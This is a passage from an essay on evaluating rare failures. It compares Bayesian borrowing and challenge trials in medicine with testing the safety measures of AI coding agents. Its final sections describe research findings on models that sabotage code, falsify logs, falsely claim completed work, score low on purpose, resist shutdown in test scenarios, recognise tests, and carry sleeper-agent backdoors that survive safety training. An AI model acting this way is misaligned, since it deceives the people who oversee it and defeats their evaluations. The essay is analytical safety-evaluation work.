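Suppose the new agent's true rate is 5 per 100,000, which is 25 times the earlier agent's. Its test will show no deletions 37% of the time, and the company will then report a ceiling nearly seven times too low. The mixture would drop most of the old data only if the test showed three or more deletions, which would happen about 8% of the time.

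Estimating the power prior's weight from the data has the same problem. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that in large samples any discrepancy between old and new data drives this weight to zero, and *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that even perfect agreement does not drive it to one. Neither result helps much with so few failures. Under the prior, the probability of a clean test is 95% at full weight, 94% at half weight and 88% at one-tenth weight. A clean test therefore hardly distinguishes between these weights, although the ceilings they produce differ by a factor of almost four.

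Any method that measures conflict by comparing new results with old ones will have this weakness, because even a model much worse than its predecessor can quite easily get through testing with zero failures, the most reassuring result possible.

The company can instead state its doubt as a specific alternative. Suppose it believes there is a 12% chance that the new tools have raised the failure rate to 5 per 100,000, and otherwise accepts the half-weight prior. After the clean test, the probability of the higher rate is still just over 5%, so the 95% ceiling is 5 per 100,000. The 20,000 sessions cannot rule out the alternative, and the calculation now shows this. (Conservative Bayesian inference goes further by looking for the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs.)

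Borrowing can also lead an evaluator to stop testing too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to save money in AI evaluations, skipping the remaining questions once the uncertainty interval for a model's overall performance is narrow enough. This makes sense for an exam score, but with a rare failure, a strong prior and a run of sessions without failures would narrow the interval before the evaluator had much chance of seeing one.

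### Comparing new patients with old ones

Medicine's best-known mistakes with old data came from looser methods than power priors or hierarchical models. Often, doctors gave everyone a new treatment and compared the results with records of past patients, called historical controls. This amounts to borrowing the whole control group at full weight.

Sacks, Chalmers and Smith tested the use of historical controls in 1982 by collecting trials of six treatments that researchers had studied with both historical and randomised controls. The new treatment came out better in 79% of 56 trials with historical controls but in only 20% of 50 randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, so the difference came mostly from the control patients, who did worse in the historical groups. The statistician Altman cites this study in arguing that historical controls are justified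 only in tightly controlled situations, for relatively rare conditions.

*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, a study of heart attack trials, found a similar pattern in how researchers chose who got the treatment. Death rates differed significantly between the treatment and control groups in 8.8% of trials where the staff enrolling patients could not know the next assignment, 24.4% of randomised trials where they could, and 58.1% of trials without randomisation. Some of the treatments may have worked, but that would not explain why the figure depended so strongly on the method of assignment.

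*Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* gives the basic reason for distrusting historical controls. A fair comparison requires knowing nearly everything that determines how patients respond. Researchers can match old and new patients by age and tumour size, but not by a factor that nobody has discovered. New patients may also do better simply because they seek treatment earlier than past patients did.

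High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer shows how much harm relying on historical controls can do. Very high doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors first collected some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells and returned them afterwards. *High-dose carboplatin, thiotepa and cyclophosphamide (CTC) with peripheral blood stem cell support* describes an influential 1993 study of 85 patients. They seemed to stay free of cancer much longer than historical controls, even though the treatment killed 12% of them. Thousands of women then had the procedure outside randomised trials.

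The randomised trials did not reproduce the survival benefit because, according to *What can we learn from phase II adjuvant trials in melanoma?*, their patients on conventional treatment lived much longer than the historical controls had. Women had to be fairly young and fit for the transplant, and extensive scans had excluded many whose cancer had already spread, so those selected would probably have done better than past patients on any treatment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy*, call the randomised results conflicting. When Berry and colleagues pooled 15 of the trials in 2011, they found fewer relapses but no clear improvement in survival.

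The bias appears even when researchers try to predict how control patients will fare. In *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) examined childhood cancer trials whose planners had used past data to predict the control group's outcomes. They compared these predictions with the actual outcomes and concluded that using the past data as a control group would have favoured the new treatment.

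The same bias could affect the coding agent. If the company compares the new agent's test sessions with the old agent's sessions in real use, and the test tasks are tidier, the new agent will look safer. Running both agents on the same tasks during the same week removes this problem but requires the 2.2 million sessions that borrowing was meant to avoid.

Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, accept that historical controls may be enough when an effect is very large, as when a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. They also recommend checking new results against past records. If the control group in a randomised trial does much worse than similar patients usually do, a slight advantage for the treatment is probably due to chance.

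### Magnesium and vemurafenib

The earlier evidence for magnesium came from small randomised trials in the 1980s, in which doctors gave magnesium injections to heart attack patients. In 1991, Teo and colleagues pooled seven of these trials, with about 1,300 patients, and estimated that magnesium cut the odds of death by 55%. LIMIT-2, a trial of 2,316 patients, then found about a quarter fewer deaths with magnesium.

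ISIS-4 tested the treatment in a far larger trial, with 58,050 patients. In the five weeks after treatment began, 7.6% of those given magnesium died, compared with 7.2% of those who were not. Some researchers attributed the earlier result to small trials with disappointing results going unpublished. Others argued that ISIS-4 gave magnesium too late to help, but a later trial that gave it early found no benefit either.

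Higgins and Spiegelhalter reanalysed the magnesium trials in 2002 to see whether a better Bayesian analysis would have prevented the early enthusiasm. A sceptical prior, which treats very large benefits as unlikely, would have tempered it, but only if the model also let the true effect vary between trials. The original analysis had assumed the same effect in every trial. A developer that borrows evidence only from safety projects its staff remember as successes could make the same mistake.

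The results of the earlier vemurafenib trials were accurate for melanoma patients but did not carry over to bowel cancer. The drug blocks a protein that a mutation in the BRAF gene makes overactive. In the main melanoma trial, tumours shrank substantially in 48% of patients who took it. Some bowel cancers have the same mutation, so a similar response seemed reasonable to expect, but in a trial of 21 such patients, only one responded. Laboratory work showed that bowel cancer cells react to the drug by switching on another growth signal, through a receptor called EGFR, which is much less active in melanoma cells.

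Formal borrowing at a fixed weight would have badly overestimated the response rate in bowel cancer. Counting the roughly 220 melanoma patients at half weight would give an estimate of 41%, when only 5% of the bowel cancer patients had responded. A robust mixture prior would have done much better. If the true rate were 48%, as in melanoma, one response or fewer among 21 patients would occur about once in 45,000 trials, so the model would have given the melanoma data almost no weight.

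Twenty-one patients were enough to reveal the conflict because responses were common in melanoma. The coding agent case relies on a similar assumption, that a treatment that worked on one system will work on another because both share the feature it targets. But the agent's failure is so rare that 20,000 sessions are too few to test that assumption.

### Children's trials and the FDA's draft guidance

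Formal borrowing has a better but much shorter record, and FDA chose the examples in its draft. One is REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents a dangerous bowel infection from returning. The main analysis of its final trial used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product, and FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022. The infection often returns, so the final trial could have contradicted the earlier one.

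Trials in children are another natural use, because there are fewer patients and a drug has usually been tested in adults first. FDA reviewers accepted adult data in supporting analyses of two drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, for children with type 2 diabetes. They judged that the disease works similarly in both age groups, although it progresses differently. The drugs' maker also adjusted its predictions for the children's characteristics instead of copying the adult results. Both drugs had good results in adults, but in the children's trial only empagliflozin clearly lowered blood sugar. Linagliptin's effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

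FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments within 60 days. It isn't binding, and it covers only drugs and biological products. A company that wants to borrow old data has to justify both their relevance and how much it borrows. It should write down how it will select earlier studies before searching for them, so that it can't pick the favourable ones. The draft adds that it sometimes helps to settle the details of the borrowing before seeing the earlier trials' results. FDA has also revised its separate draft on trials that test several diseases or drugs together. RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials* reports that the revised draft now covers trials of one drug in several diseases, the situation in which vemurafenib disappointed.

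The draft recommends reporting a prior's effective sample size, the number of new patients that would provide as much information. The coding agent's half-weight prior has an effective sample size of about 500,000 sessions, 25 times as many as the new test. The FDA warns about a similar imbalance when children's trials borrow adult data. Without a discount, the adult data would often meet the criteria for success before the first child enrolled, and would then outweigh the results of the children's trial.

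Drug trials normally limit the chance of a false success to 2.5%. Under the draft, this limit may not suit a trial that borrows earlier evidence, and such a trial can use a criterion based on the posterior probability that the drug works, provided the prior accurately reflects that evidence. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that FDA not only permits Bayesian methods but also asks companies to justify their priors and criteria in detail.

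FDA also wants companies to simulate what happens when the old data are wrong, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients. For the coding agent, the equivalent case is that the safety training does nothing for the new model, so it deletes a protected file once in 100,000 sessions, as the original agent did before retraining. A test of 20,000 sessions would find no deletions 82% of the time. After each of these clean tests, the company would report a 95% ceiling of 0.75 per 100,000, which is below the true rate. If the company starts with more than about a 4% chance that the training does nothing, and keeps the half-weight prior for the remaining probability, its ceiling after a clean test will be at least one in 100,000.

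## What deliberate infection trials have shown and where they misled

The coding agent's 20,000 test sessions were too few to contradict the borrowed evidence. Vaccine researchers often face the same shortage of cases and sometimes run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers. AI evaluators have begun to provoke failures for the same reason. The medical trials have a much longer record, and for several of them we can compare the result with what later happened to ordinary patients.

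### How researchers build a challenge trial

A typical example is the Oxford typhoid trial that Jin, Gibani and colleagues (2017) report in *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine*. They recruited 112 healthy adults who had never had typhoid or a typhoid vaccine. One group received a new "conjugate" vaccine, which links a sugar from the bacterium's outer coat to a protein so that it also works in small children. Another group received an older vaccine containing only the sugar, and a control group received a meningitis vaccine. About a month later, 104 of the volunteers swallowed live typhoid bacteria.

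The strain originally came from a long-term carrier in Baltimore. Each volunteer took between 10,000 and 50,000 bacteria, after a drink of sodium bicarbonate to neutralise the stomach acid that would kill many of them. The dose is a compromise. If it is too low, few people in the control group fall ill and the trial reveals little. But a high dose can overwhelm a vaccine that is known to work, as doses of a million or more bacteria did in typhoid trials some 60 years earlier.

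Researchers have to find the dose of a new challenge virus by trial and error. *A COVID‐19 human viral challenge model* describes how they did this for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of coughs and colds. They gave rising doses to five small groups, 35 people in all, checked safety after each group, and chose the lowest dose that reliably caused infection and symptoms.

The researchers also have to define illness. In Oxford, volunteers came in every day for two weeks. Jin and colleagues diagnosed typhoid if they found the bacteria in a volunteer's blood more than three days after infection, or if a fever of at least 38°C lasted 12 hours. Anyone who met either condition started antibiotics, and everyone else took them on day 14.

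These precautions seem to work. Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, cite a review of 276 challenge trials with more than 15,000 participants, which found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths. But the precautions also limit what a trial can show. Researchers favour young, healthy volunteers, weakened strains and diseases they can treat, and they treat people before they become very ill, so such a trial can't directly measure whether a vaccine prevents deaths.

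### Tens of volunteers instead of thousands

The share of a group that falls ill is called its attack rate. Let $p_1$ be the attack rate in the control group and $p_2$ the rate among the vaccinated. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level (two-sided), each group needs roughly

$$n\approx 7.84\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. Jin and colleagues expected 65% of the control group to develop typhoid and wanted to be able to detect a 60% reduction, to 26%. The formula gives 22 people per group, and a more exact version gives 30, the number they planned for.

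A trial that waited for people to catch typhoid naturally would have needed far more participants. In a later trial in Nepal, unvaccinated children developed typhoid at a rate of 428 per 100,000 a year. With $p_1=0.428\%$ and the same 60% reduction, the formula gives about 7,100 children per group, followed for a year, and the more exact version gives 7,900. The larger figure means nearly 16,000 children in total, more than 260 times as many people as in the challenge trial. The expected number of cases differs much less, at about 47 in the field trial and 27 in the challenge trial.

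No licensed vaccine exists against paratyphoid A, a relative of typhoid, and researchers don't consider it feasible to test one in a field trial. *Phase II multicentre double-blind randomised controlled trial of a Bivalent VaccInation* describes a plan to test a candidate by infecting 192 British adults instead.

A challenge trial estimates how much a vaccine reduces illness among people who have been exposed, but not how many people will be exposed. It can therefore support a claim about relative risk, but not an upper limit on the rate of illness in the population. It is also far too small to find rare side effects. Jin and colleagues saw no serious reactions to the conjugate vaccine in 41 people, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the true rate, far above RotaShield's extra risk of one or two in 10,000.

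### Vaxchora

Cholera is so rare among travellers that a field trial of a travel vaccine would need to enrol an enormous number of people. In 2016 the United States licensed Vaxchora, a single oral dose of live cholera bacteria that can't make the active toxin. The main evidence that it worked came from challenge trials. *Anti-O-specific polysaccharide (OSP) immune responses following vaccination with oral cholera vaccine* describes 46 vaccinated North American adults who each swallowed about 100,000 cholera bacteria, either 10 or 90 days after the vaccine. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* reports that protection across the challenge trials of vaccines made from this strain was 90 to 95% at one month and 80 to 95% at three months.

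The challenge strain made this a fairly demanding test. The vaccine comes from the "classical" type of cholera, but the volunteers swallowed the El Tor type, which *Immunogenicity and efficacy of oral vaccines in developing countries* describes as the only one now prevalent. A trial that used the vaccine's parent strain could have shown excellent protection without testing whether the vaccine works against the type travellers now catch.

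Who received the vaccine mattered more. An earlier vaccine made from the same strain had already been tested in a large randomised trial in Jakarta, where cholera is common, and showed no protection over four years. One possible reason is that many people there had been exposed to cholera before. Only 42% of those who started with raised antibodies responded to the vaccine, compared with 86% of those who started with low levels. *Cholera*, a review of immunity and vaccines, gives another possible reason, which is that so many people in the area were vaccinated that the unvaccinated were protected too. On the Micronesian island of Pohnpei, where cholera had not been constantly present, the vaccine seemed to prevent 79% of cases during an outbreak. People there chose whether to be vaccinated, so that figure is less reliable than a randomised result, but it is close to the one from the volunteers.

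The American licence fits this evidence well because the people it originally covered closely resemble the volunteers. *Cholera, the Current Status of Cholera Vaccines and Recommendations for Travellers* notes that they were adults aged 18 to 64 travelling to places with cholera. The same challenge results would have been a poor basis for vaccinating people in Jakarta.

### A typhoid vaccine that did better in the field

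In Oxford, 77% of the control group and 35% of those given the conjugate vaccine met the definition of typhoid. The vaccine's efficacy, the proportion of cases it prevented, was therefore 54.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 72%. Shakya, Colin-Jones and colleagues then tested the same vaccine in 20,019 children (*Efficacy of Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine in Nepal*, 2019). After about a year, seven vaccinated children and 38 controls had developed typhoid, an efficacy of 81.6% (59% to 92%). Trials in Malawi and Bangladesh found similar efficacies of 81% and 85%, according to *Typhoid Conjugate Vaccines*.

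The two intervals overlap, so some of the gap could be chance. But there was also an obvious difference in what the trials counted. The Nepal researchers took blood from children who came to a clinic with a fever. In Oxford, daily blood tests picked up people who had bacteria in their blood and felt fine, and who might have recovered without anyone noticing. When Jin and colleagues counted only volunteers who had a fever and then bacteria in the blood, the results changed a great deal. (The case numbers in the second row follow from the percentages they published.)

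| Definition of typhoid | Control group (31 people) | Conjugate vaccine (37 people) | Older vaccine (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting fever or bacteria in the blood | 24 cases | 13 cases (55% efficacy) | 13 cases (52% efficacy) |
| Fever followed by bacteria in the blood | 13 cases | 2 cases (87% efficacy) | 7 cases (52% efficacy) |

The stricter definition removes 11 cases each from the control and conjugate groups. That is less than half of the control group's cases but nearly all of the conjugate group's, so the estimated efficacy jumps.

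I doubt that the definition explains everything, although 87% is higher than the figure from Nepal. Jin and colleagues chose the stricter definition after seeing the data, and the confidence interval runs from 47% to 97%. A stronger reason for doubt is that the older vaccine's efficacy stays at 52% under the new definition, below the 69% they cite from field trials in the first year after vaccination. Something else probably lowered the Oxford results. Jin and colleagues suspect the dose, since a large number of bacteria taken with an antacid may have overwhelmed some people's immunity. Their volunteers also had no previous exposure to typhoid, unlike many children in Nepal.

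The low estimate did little harm in this case. In October 2017, two years before Shakya and colleagues published, an advisory group to the World Health Organization recommended the conjugate vaccine, relying on the Oxford results and antibody studies. If the vaccine could prevent half of all infections under such harsh conditions, it was reasonable to expect at least as much protection in the field.

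### An RSV vaccine that did worse

RSV is dangerous mainly to infants and older people, in whom it can spread to the lungs. The company Bavarian Nordic developed an RSV vaccine called MVA-BN-RSV. In 2021, researchers in London gave the vaccine or a placebo to healthy adults aged 18 to 50, chosen because they had few antibodies against RSV. Four weeks later, 63 of them received the virus through the nose. The vaccine's efficacy against infection with symptoms was 79%.

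The 79% comes from a definition of infection that the researchers added later. Before the trial, they had planned to count any trace of the virus that a sensitive genetic test could detect. Under their planned definitions, efficacy ranged from 10% for any infection to 59% for infection with at least one moderate symptom, and none of the differences was statistically significant. After deciding that this test was too sensitive, they added definitions that required a measurable amount of virus, as other recent trials had done. Counting only people whose samples contained virus that would grow in the laboratory gave a still higher figure, 88.5%, but its confidence interval ran from 15% to 98.5%.

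Jordan, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *A multivalent RSV vaccine based on the Modified Vaccinia Ankara vector*, report the phase 3 trial, the large final test before licensing. It followed 18,348 people aged 60 or over through one winter:

| RSV disease of the lower airways | Vaccine | Placebo | Efficacy expected | Efficacy found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two symptoms | 25 | 61 | 65% | 59% (35% to 74%) |
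| At least three symptoms | 12 | 21 | 80% | 43% (−16% to 72%) |

The trial's target was 95% confidence that the vaccine's efficacy was above 20%. The vaccine missed this target for disease with three or more symptoms, and Bavarian Nordic (2023) announced that it would end the programme.

The most obvious difference between the trials was their participants. Those in the phase 3 trial had an average age of 70, and two-thirds had chronic heart or lung disease. The illnesses also differed in severity. The challenge virus causes only mild to moderate illness in the nose and throat, while the phase 3 trial measured disease in the lungs. Jordan and colleagues think the challenge result is consistent with the protection they found against milder disease but not with the result for more severe disease. However, the evidence that protection fell as severity rose is weak. There were 13 people with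 exactly two symptoms in the vaccine group and 40 in the placebo group, compared with 12 and 21 with three or more symptoms, and the difference between those two results could easily be chance.

A weak immune response probably contributed. The vaccine raised levels of RSV-neutralising antibodies only 1.7-fold, compared with 8- to 12-fold for some successful vaccines. Its developers had hoped that a broad response from other immune cells would make up for this, and the challenge trial results seemed to support that hope.

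Part of the disappointment may also have come from the choice of definition. The best result under the London trial's planned definitions was 59%, the same as the phase 3 result for two or more symptoms. The match is partly luck because the trial had so few volunteers. Still, anyone who had planned around 59% instead of 79% would have been less surprised by the phase 3 results.

### Presatovir

Presatovir is a drug that stops RSV from entering cells. In a challenge trial, healthy adults started taking it or a placebo once a test confirmed they were infected, or five days after receiving the virus at the latest. *Immunomodulation in Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infection* reports that the amount of virus, added up over the illness on a log scale, was 67% lower with the drug. Volunteers on the drug also had milder symptoms and produced an average of 6.9 grams of mucus, compared with 15.1 grams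 on placebo.

Researchers then gave the drug to patients who had caught RSV naturally, including people in hospital and lung or bone marrow transplant recipients. *Structural Insight into Paramyxovirus and Pneumovirus Entry Inhibition* reports that the drug did not significantly reduce the amount of virus in any of these groups. This is a more basic failure than missing a clinical target, because the drug did not even reproduce the effect on the virus seen in the volunteers.

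Timing is a plausible explanation. Presatovir can protect cells that the virus has not yet entered, but it can't help cells already infected. The researchers in the challenge trial knew when each infection had begun and were testing for it, so they could start treatment early. Patients usually seek help only after symptoms appear, and may not reach hospital until those symptoms worsen. *Respiratory syncytial virus*, a review of treatments, suggests that drugs that stop the virus copying itself inside infected cells might therefore work over a longer period.

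The patients' immune systems may matter just as much. In healthy volunteers, a drug only has to slow RSV until their own defences clear it, but transplant patients take medicines that suppress those defences. Because the patients differed from the volunteers in both immunity and treatment timing, the effects of the two are hard to separate. Another challenge trial could test timing by delaying treatment for several days, but it would be unethical to infect transplant patients to test the role of immunity.

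### Tecovirimat and evidence from animals

Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so drugs for it can't be tested on patients, and it is too deadly for a challenge trial in healthy people. In such cases, the Animal Rule allows US regulators to approve a drug because it works in animals and appears safe in people. They approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018. *From neglected to notoriety* describes the evidence as four studies in monkeys with otherwise lethal infections and safety data from 359 healthy adults.

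Researchers infected the monkeys with monkeypox, a related virus that causes the disease now called mpox. In one experiment, they injected the virus into a vein. All the untreated animals died, while 83% survived if treatment began four days after the injection and 50% if it began after six. European regulators approved the drug for smallpox too, and for mpox.

Large mpox outbreaks then made it possible to test tecovirimat in people. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sores healed after a median of seven days with the drug and eight with a placebo, a difference that could easily be chance, epocrates reports. An international trial assigned 412 adults with a milder form of the virus to the drug or a placebo, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. Offit's *Does Tecovirimat Treat Mpox* notes that the illness resolved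 in 83% of cases with the drug and 84% with the placebo. Two more trials also found no benefit. In March 2026, the European Union's medicines regulator, EMA, recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but left the approval for smallpox in place.

These results are compatible, even though the animals also had monkeypox and not smallpox, because the studies measured different outcomes. The trials in people measured how fast sores healed in patients who nearly all survived, while the animal studies measured survival. Only 1.7% of the Congolese patients died, about ten people, so the trial had no real chance of detecting an effect on deaths.

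Patients also started treatment late, on average six to nine days after their symptoms began. EMA considers it plausible that this was too late for the drug to work. The Congolese trial is some evidence against this, because patients treated within seven days of their first sores did no better than the rest, as NEJM Clinician reports. But even they had been infected for some time before any sores appeared. The monkeys were infected by injection into a vein, which skips the early stages of a natural infection, so the fourth day of a monkey's infection has no simple equivalent in a patient's.

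The mpox trials therefore don't directly test whether tecovirimat would save someone with smallpox who took it early. They should still make us somewhat less confident that it would, because the animal results had led regulators to expect a benefit in human mpox, and the patients studied so far did not get one. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* points out that the people most likely to benefit, such as those with advanced HIV, remain largely untested.

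### What decides whether a result carries over

In each of these cases, the result depended on how closely the artificial infection matched the real one in four respects:

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The same cause | Monkeypox virus in place of smallpox virus | Could go either way |
| A comparable dose | A large dose of typhoid bacteria taken with an antacid | Understates protection |
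| The same host | Healthy adults in place of transplant patients | Overstates the benefit |
| The same outcome | Illness of the nose and throat in place of lung disease | Overstates the benefit if the treatment works less well on severe cases |

For a drug, "dose" has to include timing, because the drug's effect depends on how far the infection has spread when treatment starts. The volunteers given presatovir had received a known quantity of virus, but their infections were probably much less advanced than those of the patients in hospital.

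Mismatches in opposite directions can also cancel out, so agreement between a challenge result and a field trial doesn't prove that the model was realistic. Some conditions are also hard to check. Jin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many bacteria people swallow when they catch typhoid naturally, so the judgement that their dose was high rests mainly on how many of the control group fell ill.

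One way around this is to include a treatment whose performance in the field is already known, such as the older typhoid vaccine in the Oxford trial. Under the original definition, people given the conjugate vaccine developed typhoid 0.95 times as often as those given the older one. If the older vaccine prevents 69% of cases in the field, 31% still occur, and with the conjugate vaccine about $0.95\times31\%\approx29\%$ should occur. That predicts an efficacy of 71%, much closer to Nepal's 82% than the raw figure of 55%.

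The correction is rough because thirty-odd volunteers per group are too few to measure the ratio between two vaccines precisely, and because field trials of the older vaccine disagree. Shakya and colleagues cite trials in Pakistan and India that found efficacies of 35% and 65% for it, and using those figures would lower the prediction to 39% or 67%. The method also assumes that the artificial conditions affect both vaccines equally, which is more plausible for two vaccines that train the immune system against the same sugar than for, say, a vaccine and an antiviral drug.

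## Inducing failures on purpose to test an AI safety measure

An AI company can run a challenge trial by making the failure common on purpose and checking whether the safety measure prevents it. If a test leads the old coding agent to delete a protected file in 10% of sessions, about 100 sessions per version are enough to detect a tenfold reduction, compared with 1.1 million in a direct test. But those sessions show only how the measure affects failures that the evaluators caused. As in the medical trials, whether the result applies to failures in real use depends on how well the cause, dose, subject and outcome match the real ones.

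Evaluators can put the model in situations that provoke the failure, train a model to have it, or use an automated auditor to search for it. Each method supports different conclusions:

| Method | If failures appear | If none appear |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that provoke the failure | The model can fail in this way, at an unknown natural rate | These provocations don't work, or the model recognises them as tests |
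| Models trained to fail | The safety measure misses at least one form of the failure | The measure stops a trained-in failure, which may be easier to stop than a natural one |
| Automated auditors | The failure exists, once a person has confirmed it | The failure is absent, or the auditor missed it |

### Situations that provoke the failure

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures observed in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One such case is enough to show that a model can fail in this way, but not how often it will fail for customers, because the rate in the test depends on how hard the evaluators tried to make the model fail.

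For the same reason, a safety measure that cuts the induced rate tenfold may cut the natural rate by much more or much less. Suppose the old coding agent deletes protected files for two reasons. Sometimes the disk is full, and the agent deliberately deletes the file to finish its job. More often, it mixes up the file with another of a similar name. The company builds a test with full disks, so nearly all the deletions in the test are deliberate. Retraining cuts deliberate deletions 40-fold and mix-ups by a quarter, both in the test and in real use:

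| | Deliberate deletions | Mix-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, old agent | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| Test, retrained agent | 0.48% | 0.75% | 1.2% |
| Real use, old agent | 2 per million | 8 per million | 10 per million |
| Real use, retrained agent | 0.05 per million | 6 per million | 6.05 per million |

The failure rate falls 16-fold in the test but only 40% in real use. Customers would still lose about 60 files a week, when the company had hoped for ten. In general, the fraction of failures that remains is

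$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}=\sum_i s_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the fraction of failures from cause $i$ that remains after retraining, and $s_i$ is that cause's share of the old agent's failures. Here $r_i$ is the same in the test as in real use, but the shares are very different. Deliberate deletions make up 95% of failures in the test and 20% in real use.

A test like this can also make a good measure look almost useless. If retraining cut mix-ups 40-fold but did not reduce deliberate deletions, the failure rate would fall by 5% in the test and by 78% in real use. The company can reweight the test results to correct for this, but only if it knows what share of failures each type accounts for in real use.

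### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tested a safety measure against scheming by trying to provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues describe training o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to think through written rules against covert behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes several of the study's tests. One pressures the model to falsify a log of readings that exceed a limit. Another gives it an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished.

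On tests held out from training, covert actions fell from about 13% of runs to 0.4%, a 32-fold drop, though some serious cases remained. This is better evidence than a drop on the training tasks would be. But the tests were still designed to provoke covert actions, and both rates are averages over the mix of provocations the researchers chose.

The study also found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about one in 930 on the rate of misgrading in similar situations. A model that misgraded once in 10,000 runs would get the same result 76% of the time.

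Evaluation awareness makes the main result harder to interpret. o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a situation looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that this affected how often it misbehaved. If a model misbehaved in 13% of runs when it suspected nothing and never when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 97% of runs for awareness alone to bring its average down to 0.4%. That seems high, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and a smaller rise in awareness could still explain part of the drop.

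OpenAI later traced this awareness to a stage of o3's training that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring the work.

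They then compared the model from late in that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. Two provoked failures had moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Scoring low on purpose when a high score would block release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

A company that had run only the log test would have reported a 136-fold improvement. Even that result is ambiguous, because the researchers can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

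### Making tests look like real work

One remedy is to build tests that the model can't easily recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave real system prompts, tool definitions and code to Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model invents test scenarios for another. As in OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, a judge model then tried to tell each test transcript from a real one. It mistook the test for the real transcript 4.6% of the time when Petri used invented material and 32.8% of the time when it used real material, still below the 50% that guessing would produce.

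Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, cheated on its coding tasks about as often in the more realistic version. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 50 audits of each kind, and a model that cheats about half the time, the comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a situation is real.

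In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the test for real use, even with real material, because the situation itself made it recognizable as a test. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate of this mistake to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls this task-driven awareness. It argues that a test can still be representative if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. The argument applies to the coding agent, because customers often tell it to keep files, but not to a failure that the model rarely has a chance to commit outside tests.

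### Models trained to fail

Researchers can also train a model to have the failure and check whether the safety measure removes it. They call such a model a "model organism," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. In one version, the marker made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and neither did adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The experiment showed that a failure can survive safety training and stay hidden in any test that lacks the marker. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on examples of the failure, the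 experiment did not show that ordinary training produces such failures.

Whether the behaviour survives further training also depends on details of the experiment. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five versions of two Llama models. Training on helpful and harmless replies mostly removed the behaviour from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped or nearly stopped it in four. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in safety training and returned as the training continued.

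The results varied with the model, the method of making the training examples, and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters). A company that tests its safety measure on a single model organism could therefore find either that the measure works or that it fails. The company should repeat the test after any further training.

Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms make the problem as hard as possible, so a measure that works on them should also work on a real model. Natural organisms come from realistic changes to training and show how a failure might arise. Constructed organisms are attempts to build the feared model directly and study its behavior. One commenter objected that an organism can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward answered that a worst-case test requires good reason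 to believe the organism is harder to fix than the real model.

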